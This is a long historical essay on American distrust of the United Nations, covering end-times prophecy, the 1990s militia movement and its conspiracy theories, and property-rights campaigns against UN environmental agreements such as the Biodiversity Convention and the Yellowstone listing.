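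The historian Matthew Avery Sutton, who wrote *American Apocalypse* (2014), told The Page 99 Test (2014), a blog about books, that believers of this period thought war was inevitable and the League therefore "a futile dream". In an interview quoted in Christian Today's *Apocalypse Soon*, he argued that they expected every nation to give up its power to a totalitarian Antichrist. This made them suspicious of their own government too. According to DTS Voice's *American Apocalypse*, a review from Dallas Theological Seminary, they counted both the League and Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal among the signs of the end. They also tried to identify the Antichrist, and the National Endowment for the Humanities lists Kaiser Wilhelm and Mussolini among their suspects. Mussolini fit the role unusually well because he governed from Rome and promised to restore its empire.

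After 1945 the UN was the obvious candidate for the prophesied world government, but its fifty-one founding members and New York headquarters didn't match the details of the prophecy well. The European Economic Community matched them better. Its six founders had signed their treaty in Rome, and Lindsey suggested in 1970 that it might grow into the ten-nation confederacy. Greece became the tenth member in 1981, but Spain and Portugal brought the total to twelve in 1986, and some writers turned to schemes that divided the whole world into ten regions.

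The mark of the beast had as many interpretations. The preacher of 1919 compared it to membership of a labour union and told Christians to keep out of such organisations. In 1933 some believers suspected the Blue Eagle, an emblem that businesses displayed to show they followed Roosevelt's industrial codes. Computers made the prophecy easier to picture, and Boyer's *When Time Shall Be No More* (1992) lists the rise of a computerised global economy among the developments that prophecy writers fitted to their scheme. In the 1970s Christian magazines passed on a report, which came from a novel, that the European Community had built a giant computer in Brussels, nicknamed "the Beast", to give everyone on earth a number.

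Shops began scanning bar codes in 1974. In *When Your Money Fails* (1981), Mary Stewart Relfe warned that the codes concealed the number 666. The pairs of thin lines at the start, middle and end of a standard American bar code do look like the pattern for a 6, but they only mark where each half of the code begins and ends. Relfe was right, however, that electronic payment would let a government or a bank cut a person off from much ordinary buying and selling. Opponents of digital money still cite Revelation 13.

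All of these identifications failed. The League dissolved in 1946, partisans shot Mussolini in 1945, and the European Union now has twenty-seven members. A careful dispensationalist can reply that the Bible names no modern institution, and that the League and the UN only show how the final empire might come about. That reply is consistent with the texts, but it also means that no institution's failure counts against the scheme, and that nobody can use the scheme to show that the UN is more dangerous than any other alliance.

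### Lindsey, Robertson and *Left Behind*

Lindsey had studied at Dallas Theological Seminary, a centre of dispensational teaching, and wrote his book with Carole Carlson in the style of news commentary. It sold more than 28 million copies. He treated the founding of Israel in 1948 as the decisive sign and suggested that the other prophesied events could follow within a generation, which he put at about forty years. He worded the forecast cautiously and kept publishing new books of prophecy after 1988.

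Pat Robertson's *The New World Order* (1991) combined Bible prophecy with a conspiracy theory and sold about half a million copies. Robertson owned a Christian television network and had run for the Republican presidential nomination in 1988. He took his title from the phrase that President George H. W. Bush was using for international relations after the Cold War. He argued that well-meaning presidents, Bush among them, might be serving a hidden group that wanted a world government under Satan, and he traced the group's history from the Illuminati, a secret society in eighteenth-century Bavaria, to modern bankers. The political scientist Michael Barkun argued in *A Culture of Conspiracy* (2003) that belief in a New World Order grew out of the two traditions that Robertson combined, Christian expectation of the Antichrist and secular theories about secret societies.

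In 1995 Michael Lind and Jacob Heilbrunn showed in *The New York Review of Books* that Robertson had relied on antisemitic authors. His bibliography included Nesta Webster, an English writer who blamed revolutions on secret societies and Jews, and Eustace Mullins, a Holocaust denier who had written about the Federal Reserve. Heilbrunn printed passages from Robertson beside closely similar passages from his sources. Robertson answered that he had never intended any antisemitism and had long supported Israel. Norman Podhoretz, a prominent Jewish conservative, accepted that the ideas had antisemitic origins but acquitted Robertson of antisemitism because of his support for Israel. Robertson wrote of European or international bankers where Webster and Mullins had accused Jews, so readers could accept the story without knowing whom it had originally blamed.

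The *Left Behind* novels (1995–2007), by Tim LaHaye and Jerry Jenkins, portray the UN as the Antichrist's instrument. LaHaye had lectured at John Birch Society training sessions. In the first novel, the Antichrist, a charming Romanian politician named Nicolae Carpathia, becomes UN Secretary-General soon after the rapture. He persuades governments to destroy nine-tenths of their weapons and give the rest to the UN, which he renames the Global Community. The disarmament closely resembles the last stage of the State Department's 1961 plan, *Freedom From War*. The fictional office is less like the real one, because the United States can veto any candidate for Secretary-General.

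The series sold nearly 80 million copies, according to the political scientist Paul Djupe. Sales are a poor measure of belief, since many buyers surely read the books as thrillers. Readers who accept the theology expect the Antichrist to arrive as a peacemaker, as he does in the plot. Reassurance about the UN's good intentions therefore has little effect on them, and a popular peace plan can alarm them more than an openly aggressive one.

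### How many Americans expect the end times

Estimates of how many Americans expect the biblical end times vary widely with the question. In September 2025, YouGov asked 1,101 adult citizens whether the world would end "as predicted in the Book of Revelation". *The Rapture* (2025) reported that 14 per cent expected this in their lifetime (21 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats) and another 32 per cent expected it later. In *The Political Implications of End Times Belief*, Djupe (2020) reported that 35 per cent of 3,100 adults agreed that the prophesied end times were very likely beginning. He and his colleagues surveyed them in late March 2020, as states were locking down against the coronavirus, and he thought fear had affected the answers.

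UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that a study by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues found that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. That figure includes people who don't expect God to end it. None of these questions concerned a world ruler or the UN. The closest measure of dispensational belief is another YouGov question, in which 42 per cent thought that, if the world ended, some people would definitely or probably go straight to heaven while others stayed behind.

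The best-known attempt to measure a political effect of end-times belief concerns climate policy. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) reasoned that people who expect history to end have less reason to make sacrifices for the distant future. They used a 2007 national survey that asked respondents how far they agreed, on a four-point scale, that global warming required immediate government action, and whether they believed that Jesus would return to earth someday. The 56 per cent who believed in his return were about 12 percentage points less likely to agree strongly with government action, after the researchers controlled for ideology, demographics, belief in the Bible's authority and distrust of the media.

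The question about Jesus was too broad to test the theory. In Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, Joe Carter objected that the Second Coming is in the Nicene Creed, which Christians with no interest in the rapture also recite. In Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, a researcher who had spent fourteen months interviewing conservative Christians pointed out that the climate question combined several claims. Respondents might reject it because they distrusted government or disliked hearing scientists predict a catastrophe. She found apathy mainly among the most fervent. One woman in a Pentecostal church called the loss of polar bears "part of the world coming to an end like it's supposed to".

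The study is also limited as evidence about sovereigntism. People who think climate policy is futile and people who think it will help build the Antichrist's government would both disagree with the statement. Barker and Bearce offered the first belief as the explanation, but their main question cannot distinguish it from the second.

### Resignation or activism

Some believers have concluded that if world government is certain to come, there is little point in political action such as signing a petition to leave the UN. The premillennialists Sutton describes saw no use in Woodrow Wilson's crusade for democracy. In the *Left Behind* novels, an armed revolt by an American president and the militias fails, and the heroes mostly preach, hide and trade secretly with others who have refused the mark. In Billet's study, people who thought divine forces controlled the end of the world were less willing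 to support measures against global dangers.

Djupe found that end-times believers took part in more political activities than other people, even after he controlled for religious tradition, church attendance, race, age, education and gender. He had expected the same resignation in political life. Believers have several possible theological reasons for taking part. Nobody knows the date, so the Antichrist's government could be centuries away, and in the meantime Christians can keep their own country from cooperating with anything that resembles it. The Christian Century's review of Sutton's book describes how white evangelicals turned "Occupy till I come", a master's order to his servants in one of Jesus's parables, into a duty to occupy the nation. LaHaye, who expected the rapture to spare Christians the tribulation, helped found the Moral Majority in 1979, and Robertson, who did not expect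 this, founded the Christian Coalition in 1989 to organise conservative voters.

Billet measured support for collective action against disasters and Djupe measured political activity in general, so their results can both be right. A believer may think no international agreement can save the world and still campaign to keep the United States out of one.

Premillennialism has not always led to distrust of central government, however. Sutton found that Black premillennialists commonly placed the Antichrist's seat in America and believed that African Americans were already living through the tribulation. When the federal government protected their civil rights against the states, they often saw this as God's work.

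## Black helicopters, the New World Order and the militias of the 1990s

When communist rule collapsed across Eastern Europe in 1989 and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, American sovereigntists lost the enemy they had blamed since 1958. They still had Robert Welch's theory of an older conspiracy behind communism, and the UN now looked to them like the conspirators' main instrument. The UN was also becoming more active. In November 1990 the Security Council, which Soviet and Western vetoes had long kept idle, authorised a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Moscow voted in favour.

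On 11 September 1990, in his *Address before a Joint Session of Congress on the Persian Gulf Crisis*, President George H. W. Bush said he hoped for "a new world order", in which countries would resist aggression together and the UN would work as its founders had intended. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Role in a New World Order* (1991) traces the idea to a 1988 UN speech by the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and concludes that the new order was "a goal not a reality".

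Writers close to the John Birch Society had used the phrase "new world order" for the conspirators' goal since the 1970s, so their readers took Bush's speech as a confession. In his *Address to the 46th Session of the United Nations General Assembly* (1991), Bush promised that no nation would have to surrender "one iota of its own sovereignty" in the new order. Believers could answer that no president would openly announce a plan to give up sovereignty. Their stronger complaint was that Bush had obtained the Security Council's approval for the Gulf War six weeks before he obtained that of Congress.

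### American soldiers under UN commanders

UN peacekeeping grew quickly after the Cold War. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that between 1988 and 1994 annual spending rose thirteenfold to $3.3 billion and the number of troops rose from about 15,000 to almost 80,000. Fewer than 4 per cent of the troops were American.

Some of those Americans were in Somalia, where supply troops served in a UN force under a Turkish general. In October 1993 Somali fighters killed eighteen American soldiers in a battle in Mogadishu. American officers had planned and commanded the raid that led to the battle, but many people at home concluded that the soldiers had died under UN command. A UN resolution had still helped to put them there, because they were hunting the associates of a warlord whose forces the UN blamed for killing its peacekeepers. In Bosnia the United States kept its ground troops out of the UN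 force, which failed in July 1995 to stop the massacre of about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. American troops went in that December under NATO command. Militia writers treated both missions as service to the New World Order, although only the first had put American troops under a UN general.

Between these events, on 3 May 1994, President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 25. He kept the directive classified but released a fifteen-page summary (Congressional Research Service, 2000). People who already distrusted him took a secret order about American troops and the UN as proof that he had handed over the army. The Militia of Montana, an armed group that John Trochmann and his relatives founded in early 1994, complained in a statement to the Senate that the government let foreigners order and control the military.

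The directive distinguishes command from operational control. According to the White House's summary, *Clinton Administration Policy on Reforming Multilateral Peace Operations* (1994), the president keeps command of all American forces but may give a UN commander operational control of a unit for a particular operation. That commander can assign the unit tasks but cannot change its mission, split it up, divide its supplies, or discipline or promote its soldiers. American officers keep their own reporting line to Washington, which can withdraw them at any time. The rest of the policy mostly made it harder for the United States to join UN operations, and it rejected a standing UN army. The original text, the White House's *PDD 25*, is now public, and its promise that the president will not relinquish command matches the summary.

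Sovereigntists were therefore wrong that Clinton had given up command, but their objection to foreign operational control was reasonable. A soldier can die carrying out a task a foreign officer assigned, whoever holds formal command. The summary also acknowledged that presidents had not traditionally sought to involve Congress or the public in UN peacekeeping.

Specialist Michael New, a 22-year-old army medic from Texas, served in a battalion based in Germany that was preparing to join about 540 Americans in a UN force in Macedonia. Its soldiers had to add a UN shoulder patch and a blue beret or cap to their uniforms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GI Who Won't Don U.N. Colors Charged*, New argued that he had sworn allegiance to the United States, not the UN. His superiors told him to research the UN's history, and several tried to persuade him to comply. On 10 October 1995 he came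 to formation in an unaltered uniform, and two hours later he refused a second chance. A court-martial convicted him of disobeying a lawful order and gave him a bad-conduct discharge.

New had a stronger legal case than the argument about his oath suggests. The magazine Chronicles, which took his side, quoted a statement in which the army's lawyers conceded that nobody had approved the insignia as the uniform regulations required. His lawyers also argued that Clinton needed Congress's approval for the deployment. The trial judge ruled the order lawful and did not let the panel, the military equivalent of a jury, consider the question. In *United States v. New* (2001), the United States Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld the conviction but acknowledged "respectable arguments on both sides" about whether the judge or the panel should have decided if the order was lawful. A civilian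 appeals court also ruled unanimously against him in 2006, according to The New York Sun's *Troops Must Don U.N. Insignia*. Neither appeals court decided whether the deployment was legal, which the trial judge had treated as a political question.

### Helicopters, tanks and road signs

Stories of unmarked black helicopters began in the 1970s, when ranchers connected them with mysterious cattle deaths. By the 1990s, some people believed the helicopters carried UN troops, or federal agents spying on gun owners. The army does fly dark, barely marked helicopters, and its special operations crews practise at night, sometimes over American cities. Police and the National Guard also used helicopters to look for marijuana.

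One of these searches started a rumour in northern Idaho in August 1994. *Black Copters*, by the local columnist Oliveria, reports that state agents in borrowed National Guard helicopters flew low enough over Bonner County to terrify livestock, and that men in green jumpsuits and helmets looked in at people's windows. Residents were soon talking about dark helicopters taking UN troops to secret exercises. They had good reason to be angry, but their own state's police were responsible, not the UN.

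Other sightings had similar explanations:

- **Foreign tanks and trucks:** People photographed Soviet-made vehicles on American bases and took them for the equipment of an occupying army. The US military used such vehicles to play the enemy in training. White vehicles with UN markings also crossed the country by rail or road on their way to missions abroad.
- **Foreign soldiers:** The Militia of Montana complained that foreign armies were training in the United States, and they were. German airmen trained in Texas and New Mexico under agreements between allies, and in August 1995 soldiers from several former communist countries joined a peacekeeping exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. They came as the government's guests and went home afterwards.
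- **Road signs:** Coloured stickers and numbers on the backs of signs were supposed to guide invading troops who could not read English. Highway departments used them to record when a sign was made or put up, so that crews knew when to replace it.

People could have settled most of these questions by calling the base or the highway department, but only if they trusted the official who answered.

In early 1995 Helen Chenoweth, a Republican elected to Congress from Idaho the year before, accused the administration of sending armed officials and helicopters on to private land to enforce the Endangered Species Act. She threatened to be one official's "worst nightmare" if it continued. The Spokesman-Review's *Chenoweth Critical Of 'Invasions'* noted that she gave no specific examples. Her accusation was against American agencies and did not involve the UN. Agents of the two services that enforced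 the act denied the accusation in The Spokesman-Review's *Chenoweth's Charge Puzzles Federal Officials*. One agent had traced a similar rumour to a marijuana flight, and his service had held public meetings in Idaho the previous summer to dispel the story.

In March about 170 people attended her hearing in Boise on excessive force by federal agents. She proposed requiring agents to get a local sheriff's written permission to carry guns. A sheriff who had criticised wildlife agents for their "bad manners" towards a rancher called this "a bad idea whose time has come", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Chenoweth Seeks Gun Control For Feds*. Congress never passed her proposal.

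### Ruby Ridge, Waco and the gun laws

Several people at the Boise hearing had come because of two sieges. The first was in August 1992 at Randy Weaver's cabin at Ruby Ridge, Idaho. Weaver, a white separatist, had failed to appear in court on a gun charge. Federal marshals watching the property got into a gunfight that killed one of them and Weaver's fourteen-year-old son. The next day an FBI sniper killed Weaver's wife, Vicki, as she stood behind the cabin door holding her baby. A jury acquitted Weaver of murder, and in 1995 the government paid the family $3.1 million.

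The second began in February 1993, when federal firearms agents raided the Branch Davidians, a religious sect near Waco, Texas, in search of illegal weapons. Four agents and six Davidians died. The FBI then surrounded the building for 51 days. FBI Grapevine (2016), a magazine for former agents, lists nine Bradley fighting vehicles and two Abrams tanks among the military equipment there. On 19 April armoured vehicles pumped tear gas into the building, a fire broke out, and more than seventy people died, many of them children. An independent inquiry concluded in 2000 that the Davidians had started the fire. But the government had taken six years to admit that agents had fired tear-gas rounds that morning that were capable of starting a fire.

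Congress passed two gun laws soon afterwards. The Brady Act of November 1993 required a five-day wait and a background check for handgun buyers. A September 1994 law banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic rifles, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, for civilians.

Militia writers linked fears of gun confiscation to the UN by arguing that a government planning to put Americans under foreign rule would have to disarm them first. *Vigilante Justice* (1997), a report by the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, describes their belief that Washington was working with the UN to disarm Americans. Some militias also circulated *Freedom From War*, the State Department's 1961 disarmament plan, as proof of a scheme to confiscate guns, although it concerned national armies, not private gun owners.

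People who expected foreign troops to come for their rifles could drill with their neighbours, whereas members of the Birch Society had written letters about a distant organisation. Dave Knight, a computer draftsman at the Boise hearing, said he had ignored politics until Ruby Ridge and Waco. He then joined the United States Militia Association, explaining, "I'm not going to wait for it to happen to me".

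### Shortwave, fax and videotape

Militias had no national headquarters, and their members distrusted newspapers and television. The Los Angeles Times' *Militias Rely on Networks of Fiery Right* compared the channels they used instead to an echo chamber, in which radio hosts, fax networks and computer users passed the same bulletins back and forth. Shortwave radio suited the militias because one transmitter could reach the whole country.

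Mark Koernke, a janitor in a University of Michigan dormitory, became known on shortwave as "Mark from Michigan". He began as a regular caller to the programme *Radio Free America*, according to WNYC Studios' *You Must Form Your Militia Units*, and later hosted his own, *The Intelligence Report*. He also made videotapes, including *America in Peril*, warning of a coming takeover. His admirers told Time that millions of people owned them. Nobody could check that figure, because viewers copied the tapes for one another.

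Linda Thompson, an Indianapolis lawyer, made *Waco: The Big Lie* (1993), in which she claimed that a tank had set the building on fire with a flame-thrower. The bright streak in her footage was most likely light reflecting off debris. In 1994 she called for an armed march on Washington and then cancelled it.

Sellers offered tapes like these at gun shows and by post. The Militia of Montana's November 1994 catalogue included *America in Peril* and, for $15, a speech by Chenoweth. In it she argued that protecting the spotted owl's habitat broke down the states' sovereignty and could lead to one-world government. She had not given permission for the sale, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Speech An Asset To Militia*, and her press secretary said she would stop it if she could.

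### The Oklahoma City bombing

On 19 April 1995, two years to the day after the fire at Waco, Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal office building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people, nineteen of them children. Terry Nichols had helped him prepare the bomb, and Michael Fortier had known of the plan. According to FBI Grapevine, McVeigh said Ruby Ridge and Waco had radicalised all three men, and he chose to bomb a federal building in response to Waco.

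McVeigh shared the militias' beliefs about the UN. Fortier testified that he and McVeigh thought it was trying to form a one-world government. McVeigh also read conspiracy literature, went to dozens of gun shows and briefly joined a Ku Klux Klan group, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Intelligence Report* (2001). He took the method from *The Turner Diaries*, a racist novel in which a truck bomb destroys the FBI's headquarters. But he chose the date and target because he wanted revenge on the federal government. Tens of millions of Americans already wanted to leave the UN in the 1980s, so hostility to it was too common to explain what three men did.

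The militias were not behind the bombing, and most of their leaders condemned it. Early reports that the police wanted Koernke for questioning were misleading. The FBI confirmed that he was not a suspect, but his shortwave station dropped him anyway.

### Militia leaders before the Senate

A Senate subcommittee under Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, invited militia leaders to explain themselves. When it had to postpone the first hearing, Specter had their written statements printed in the Congressional Record's *Hearings on Terrorism* (1995). The Militia of Montana denounced the bombing and listed about sixteen complaints, only a few of which concerned foreigners. The rest were about executive orders, taxes, Waco, police raids on the wrong houses and land taken to protect the kangaroo rat. Leroy Crenshaw, a Black schoolteacher in Massachusetts who belonged to no militia but had lost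 a dispute with the tax authorities, wrote in another statement that white Americans were beginning to suffer what Black Americans had always known.

The leaders made a worse impression in person on 15 June. Bob Fletcher of the Militia of Montana testified that the government had weather-tampering techniques and that the New World Order would use them to starve millions of Americans. He cited 85 tornadoes as evidence, saying he did not believe they could be an accident. Norman Olson, a Baptist minister who had helped found the Michigan Militia, blamed the Japanese for the Oklahoma City bombing, a theory that was partly why he had lost his command. James Johnson of Ohio called the militia "the civil rights issue of the '90s". The Roanoke Times' *Militias Share Their 'Burden' Just 'Regular Guys' Who See Plots* (1995) also reports that John Bohlman, a Montana prosecutor, testified that he had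 received forty death threats after arresting Trochmann.

Trochmann thought the hearing had gone well. "The Senate got their comeuppance", he said in The Spokesman-Review's *Appearance In D.C. A Success, Militiamen Say*. Later that year, Congress granted the militias' most reasonable request by holding public hearings on Waco and Ruby Ridge. The FBI also changed its approach, and in 1996 it waited 81 days until the Montana Freemen, an armed group of tax protesters, surrendered without a shot being fired.

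### How many there were

Nobody knew how many people belonged to militias. *ADL on Domestic Terrorism* (Halpern, 1995), presented to Congress in May 1995, gave the Anti-Defamation League's estimate of about 10,000 members in more than half the states, based on rallies, broadcasts, literature and news reports. Six weeks later, law officers at the Senate hearing cited civil rights groups' estimates of more than 100,000. The Militia of Montana claimed that ten million Americans took part in "patriot/militia activities".

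The Southern Poverty Law Center, an Alabama civil rights organisation that opposed the movement, counted groups instead of members and found 858 "Patriot" groups in 1996. The Spokesman-Review's *More Extremist Groups Active In U.S. In '96* shows that only 380 of them were armed militias. The others included churches, publishers, radio broadcasters and 112 "common-law courts" set up by people who rejected the official courts. The John Birch Society was also on the list. At least 101 of the groups promoted white supremacist or antisemitic ideas.

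The center's figures for 1995 conflict. It described the 1996 total as a rise of 6 per cent, which implies about 810 groups in 1995, but its later figures give 224. Specter used 224 in 1995 as the number of militias alone, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Citizens Want Believable Government*. Charts that show the movement almost quadrupling after the bombing are therefore probably comparing militias with a much broader category of groups.

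The decline is clearer in the Southern Poverty Law Center's counts, which fell from 523 groups in 1997 to 435 in 1998, just over 210 in 1999 and 194 in 2000. The bombing had immediately driven out the less committed members. The center's *Once Popular Patriot Leader John Trochmann Now Leads 'Mail Order Militia'* adds that others left because they feared arrest, joined openly racist groups or grew tired of waiting for a revolution. In early 2001 Olson offered to bring armed men to defend an Indianapolis church that federal agents were about to seize over unpaid taxes, but the church turned him down.

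## Property-rights campaigns against UN land and wildlife agreements, 1990–2000

Helen Chenoweth's speech about the spotted owl, which the Militia of Montana sold by mail, came out of a dispute over land that began before the militias formed. Ranchers, loggers, miners and small landowners had spent years fighting federal environmental rules, and in the early 1990s some of them concluded that the UN was behind those rules. They lobbied Congress by fax and telephone, and had more success there than the John Birch Society ever did.

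### What the agreements require

A government nominates an area of ecological interest as a biosphere reserve, and a council of 34 governments at UNESCO admits it to a network for research and conservation. UNESCO recommends a protected core, a surrounding buffer zone and an outer area where people live and work. No treaty governs the reserves, and UNESCO's only sanction is to remove a neglected site from the network. By the late 1990s the United States had 47 reserves.

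The World Heritage Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty. The United States proposed it and in 1973 became the first country to ratify it. Each member promises to protect natural and historic sites of outstanding value on its own territory. A committee of 21 members keeps the list of sites and can place a site on a second list, the List of World Heritage in Danger. The committee cannot fine a government or give it orders. As the Congressional Research Service's *World Heritage Convention and U.S. National Parks* (2001) explains, most of the twenty American sites already had protection as national parks or monuments.

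The Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened for signature at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, is also binding, but its duties are loose. Members agree to conserve species and habitats, use them sustainably and share the benefits of genetic material with the countries it comes from. Article 8 calls for protected areas and for environmentally sound development next to them, "as far as possible and as appropriate". The treaty sets no acreage for protected areas and leaves many details to later conferences of its members. It also forbids reservations, which would let a country exempt itself from particular clauses.

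### The Wise Use movement

Many of the campaigners belonged to the Wise Use movement, which took its name from a 1988 conference in Reno, Nevada. Its main organiser, Ron Arnold, wanted loggers, miners, ranchers and off-road drivers to form a mass movement against environmentalists. Critics called it a front for industry, and industry did pay for much of it. Mining companies supplied most of the budget of one of the largest groups, People for the West!, and makers of off-road vehicles supported another, the Blue Ribbon Coalition. But sawmill workers whose jobs depended on federal timber had grievances of their own.

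Senator Larry Craig reminded his colleagues in 1994 that the federal government controlled 63 per cent of Idaho. A decision in Washington about grazing or logging could therefore close a town's main employer. After the northern spotted owl was listed as threatened in 1990, court orders stopped most timber sales in the old federal forests of the Pacific Northwest. Private owners objected to the Endangered Species Act and the wetlands rules because these could prevent them from building on their own land. After *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), they could count on compensation only if a rule destroyed all of the land's economic value.

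All these rules came from Congress, federal agencies and American courts. The campaigners' best reason for also worrying about a treaty was that they had seen broadly worded laws applied more and more widely. Senator Conrad Burns of Montana argued that officials had twisted the intent of the Endangered Species Act and could do the same with the Biodiversity Convention.

### The Senate and the Biodiversity Convention

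President Bush refused to sign the Biodiversity Convention in 1992 because of its clauses on patents, biotechnology and funding. President Clinton signed it in June 1993 and sent it to the Senate with seven "understandings" on those points, which won over the drug and biotechnology industries. On 29 June 1994 the Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 16 votes to 3, with five Republicans in favour.

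Sovereignty International's *How the Convention on Biodiversity was defeated* (1998), the activists' own account, describes the next three months almost day by day. On 5 July Tom McDonnell of the American Sheep Industry Association called Henry Lamb, who ran a coalition of property-rights groups called the Environmental Conservation Organization. Lamb drafted a letter of opposition, and they faxed it to 75 groups, asking them to send it on. Another coalition, the Alliance for America, had a fax network of 4,400 organisations and individuals. Michael Coffman, a forest scientist and a director of the Maine Conservation Rights Institute, lobbied the staff of Senate majority leader George Mitchell, a Maine Democrat.

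On 3 August Mitchell scheduled the vote for 8 August. Coffman sent an alert through the network that night. The next day calls and faxes swamped the Senate, and farm and cattle lobbyists briefed about fifty aides. On 5 August thirty-five Republican senators, enough to defeat the treaty on their own, asked Mitchell for a delay and warned that they would accept no limit on debate. Mitchell took the vote off the schedule that day.

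In their letter, printed in the Congressional Record's *Convention on Biological Diversity* (1994), the senators asked whether the "alien species" to be eradicated under Article 8 might include cattle. They also asked how the treaty would affect the Endangered Species Act and how the Senate could review provisions that a later conference would write. The State Department answered within three days that livestock were domesticated rather than alien species, that no American law would have to change, and that the United States would not accept binding settlement of disputes. Three cabinet secretaries then gave farm groups written assurances. By late September, most of the groups had dropped or softened their objections, according to a Washington Post editorial.

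The farm groups' allies in the Senate continued to oppose the treaty. Jesse Helms of North Carolina called the text a "mere preamble" and said the real treaty was still to come. The administration replied that no amendment or protocol could bind the United States without its consent. But it promised only that it "would expect" to send protocols to the Senate, depending on their subject. Presidents often make international agreements without the Senate, so Helms was right to want a firmer promise.

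On 29 September Mitchell announced a vote for four o'clock the next afternoon. Coffman sent colour maps to Washington overnight, and Senate aides enlarged them into six-foot-wide posters. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas cited them on the floor to show what the treaty would mean. "I do not know if they are accurate yet", she admitted in the Congressional Record's *Opposing Consideration of the Convention on Bio-Diversity* (1994), adding that the treaty's supporters did not know either. Mitchell withdrew the treaty again, and the Senate has never voted on it.

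### Coffman's map

The version of Coffman's map that still circulates covers the whole country. Red areas are reserves and corridors with little or no human use, yellow areas are buffer zones with strict controls, and the land left for normal use is mostly in scattered patches. No UN body drew the map, though people who share it commonly describe it as the UN's plan to close half of the United States to human beings. *Explained*, a discussion on the debunking website Metabunk, lists the sources credited on the map, including Article 8 of the convention, a passage in the UN's *Global Biodiversity Assessment* and a 1992 article on the Wildlands Project.

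The figure of one half comes from the Wildlands Project. Dave Foreman, a founder of the radical environmental movement Earth First!, had started this private group with several biologists. In the 1992 article, the biologist Reed Noss proposed that core reserves and corridors eventually cover at least half of the 48 contiguous states. Coffman did not invent this ambition, but the group had no power to carry it out.

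In 1995 the UN Environment Programme published the *Global Biodiversity Assessment*, a scientific review of more than a thousand pages. It recommended large reserves with buffer zones and connecting corridors, and mentioned the Wildlands Project as a controversial example that might cover up to 30 per cent of the United States. Coffman treated the review as instructions for carrying out the treaty, but the treaty mentions neither the review nor the Wildlands Project and lets each country decide which areas to protect. The "draft protocol" on connecting habitats that Hutchison quoted was probably an extract from the review, in which case she made a similar mistake.

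The activists caught their opponents in one error. According to Sovereignty International, the Chicago Tribune reported on the morning of the debate that the assessment did not exist, although the sheep association had just sent senators a draft chapter of it.

According to the map's fine print, it stopped ratification, but Sovereignty International's chronology makes that doubtful. The chronology mentions only maps of the north-eastern states. According to it, Mitchell's office told one of Coffman's colleagues about an hour before the debate that the treaty would not go to a vote. The maps had reached Mitchell that morning and may have had some influence. But the thirty-five Republicans had signed their letter eight weeks earlier, without mentioning the Wildlands Project, and Congress was about to adjourn with several filibusters already under way. The faxes and the farm lobby's questions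 in early August probably mattered much more, because they turned a treaty with little organised opposition into one that would take days of debate. That November the Republicans won the Senate, and Helms became chairman of the committee that would have had to approve the treaty again.

### Yellowstone and the New World Mine

The next dispute was over a gold mine that Crown Butte Mines wanted to open at the New World site in Montana, within about three miles of Yellowstone National Park. Since 1993 state and federal agencies had been preparing an environmental impact statement, the study federal law requires before such a project can go ahead. In February 1995 fourteen environmental groups asked the World Heritage Committee to look into the danger to the park.

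The Clinton administration welcomed the committee. George Frampton, an assistant secretary of the interior, wrote that Yellowstone was in danger, invited an inspection and offered to pay for it. The visitors came for three days in September. Their chairman, Adul Wichiencharoen of Thailand, reportedly said that millions of acres of surrounding forest should count as an extension of the park. The remark would have alarmed nearby landowners, and activists quoted it for years.

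The committee did not adopt his idea. The World Heritage Committee's December 1995 decision, *Yellowstone National Park (United States of America)*, put the park on the danger list because of sewage leaks, threats to native trout, road building, pressure from visitors, and the possible effects of the mine and of plans to control disease in bison. The committee recorded that whether to permit the mine was "entirely a domestic decision". It asked for progress reports but did not order a buffer zone or tell anyone to stop the mine. However, it noted that it had a responsibility to act even without a government's request.

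In August 1996, before the agencies had finished their study, Crown Butte agreed to give up the mine for federal property. Congress later provided $65 million in cash instead. David Rovig, one of the company's founders, resigned from the board with three other directors rather than accept the deal. He testified in the House Committee on Resources' *American Land Sovereignty Protection Act* (1999) that the company had spent $40 million and followed every rule.

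The political scientist Jeremy Rabkin made the strongest argument against the listing in *The Yellowstone Affair* (1997). He objected that officials who disliked the mine had bypassed the procedure Congress had set for such disputes, which included scientific study, public comment and court review, and had obtained a verdict from a foreign committee that answered to no American voter. Rabkin wrote that international obligations served as a "cover story" for what the officials wanted to do. The inspectors had told reporters that they would wait for the impact statement, but they voted before even a draft existed. Environmental groups at once used the listing against the mine. Rabkin did not claim that the UN had seized the park, and he conceded that the mine might have failed anyway.

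Bruce Vento, a Democratic congressman from Minnesota, replied that the mine was a problem because it was near a national park, not because it was near a World Heritage site. He said the United Nations had no more control over American land than the Olympic committee has over an athlete who wins a gold medal. On the day of the listing, the U.S. Department of the Interior promised in its *Statement by Department of Interior on Designation of Yellowstone National Park* (1995) that the listing would not affect the study of the mine.

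Rabkin noticed a weakness in this defence. The same officials warned Congress that the United States would lose influence over other countries' parks if it left the system. A listing that can embarrass other governments into changing their plans can do the same to the American government. The Congressional Research Service gives examples of such pressure, including a 1993 case in which the committee helped the United States oppose a Canadian mine near Glacier Bay.

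The record suggests that the listing did little to stop the New World Mine. Clinton had declared a moratorium on new claims in the area the month before the inspectors came, as The Independent's *Gold rush strikes vein of protest* reported at the time. In The New American's *The United Nations' Big Green Machine* (2000), Chenoweth reversed the order and wrote that Clinton had used the committee's finding as cover. In October 1995 a federal judge had also ruled that Crown Butte was breaking the Clean Water Act by letting polluted water drain from old workings on the site, which exposed the company to heavy penalties. Rabkin was right that the administration used the committee for political support, but voters could hold Clinton responsible for that, since he was running for re-election when he announced the buyout.

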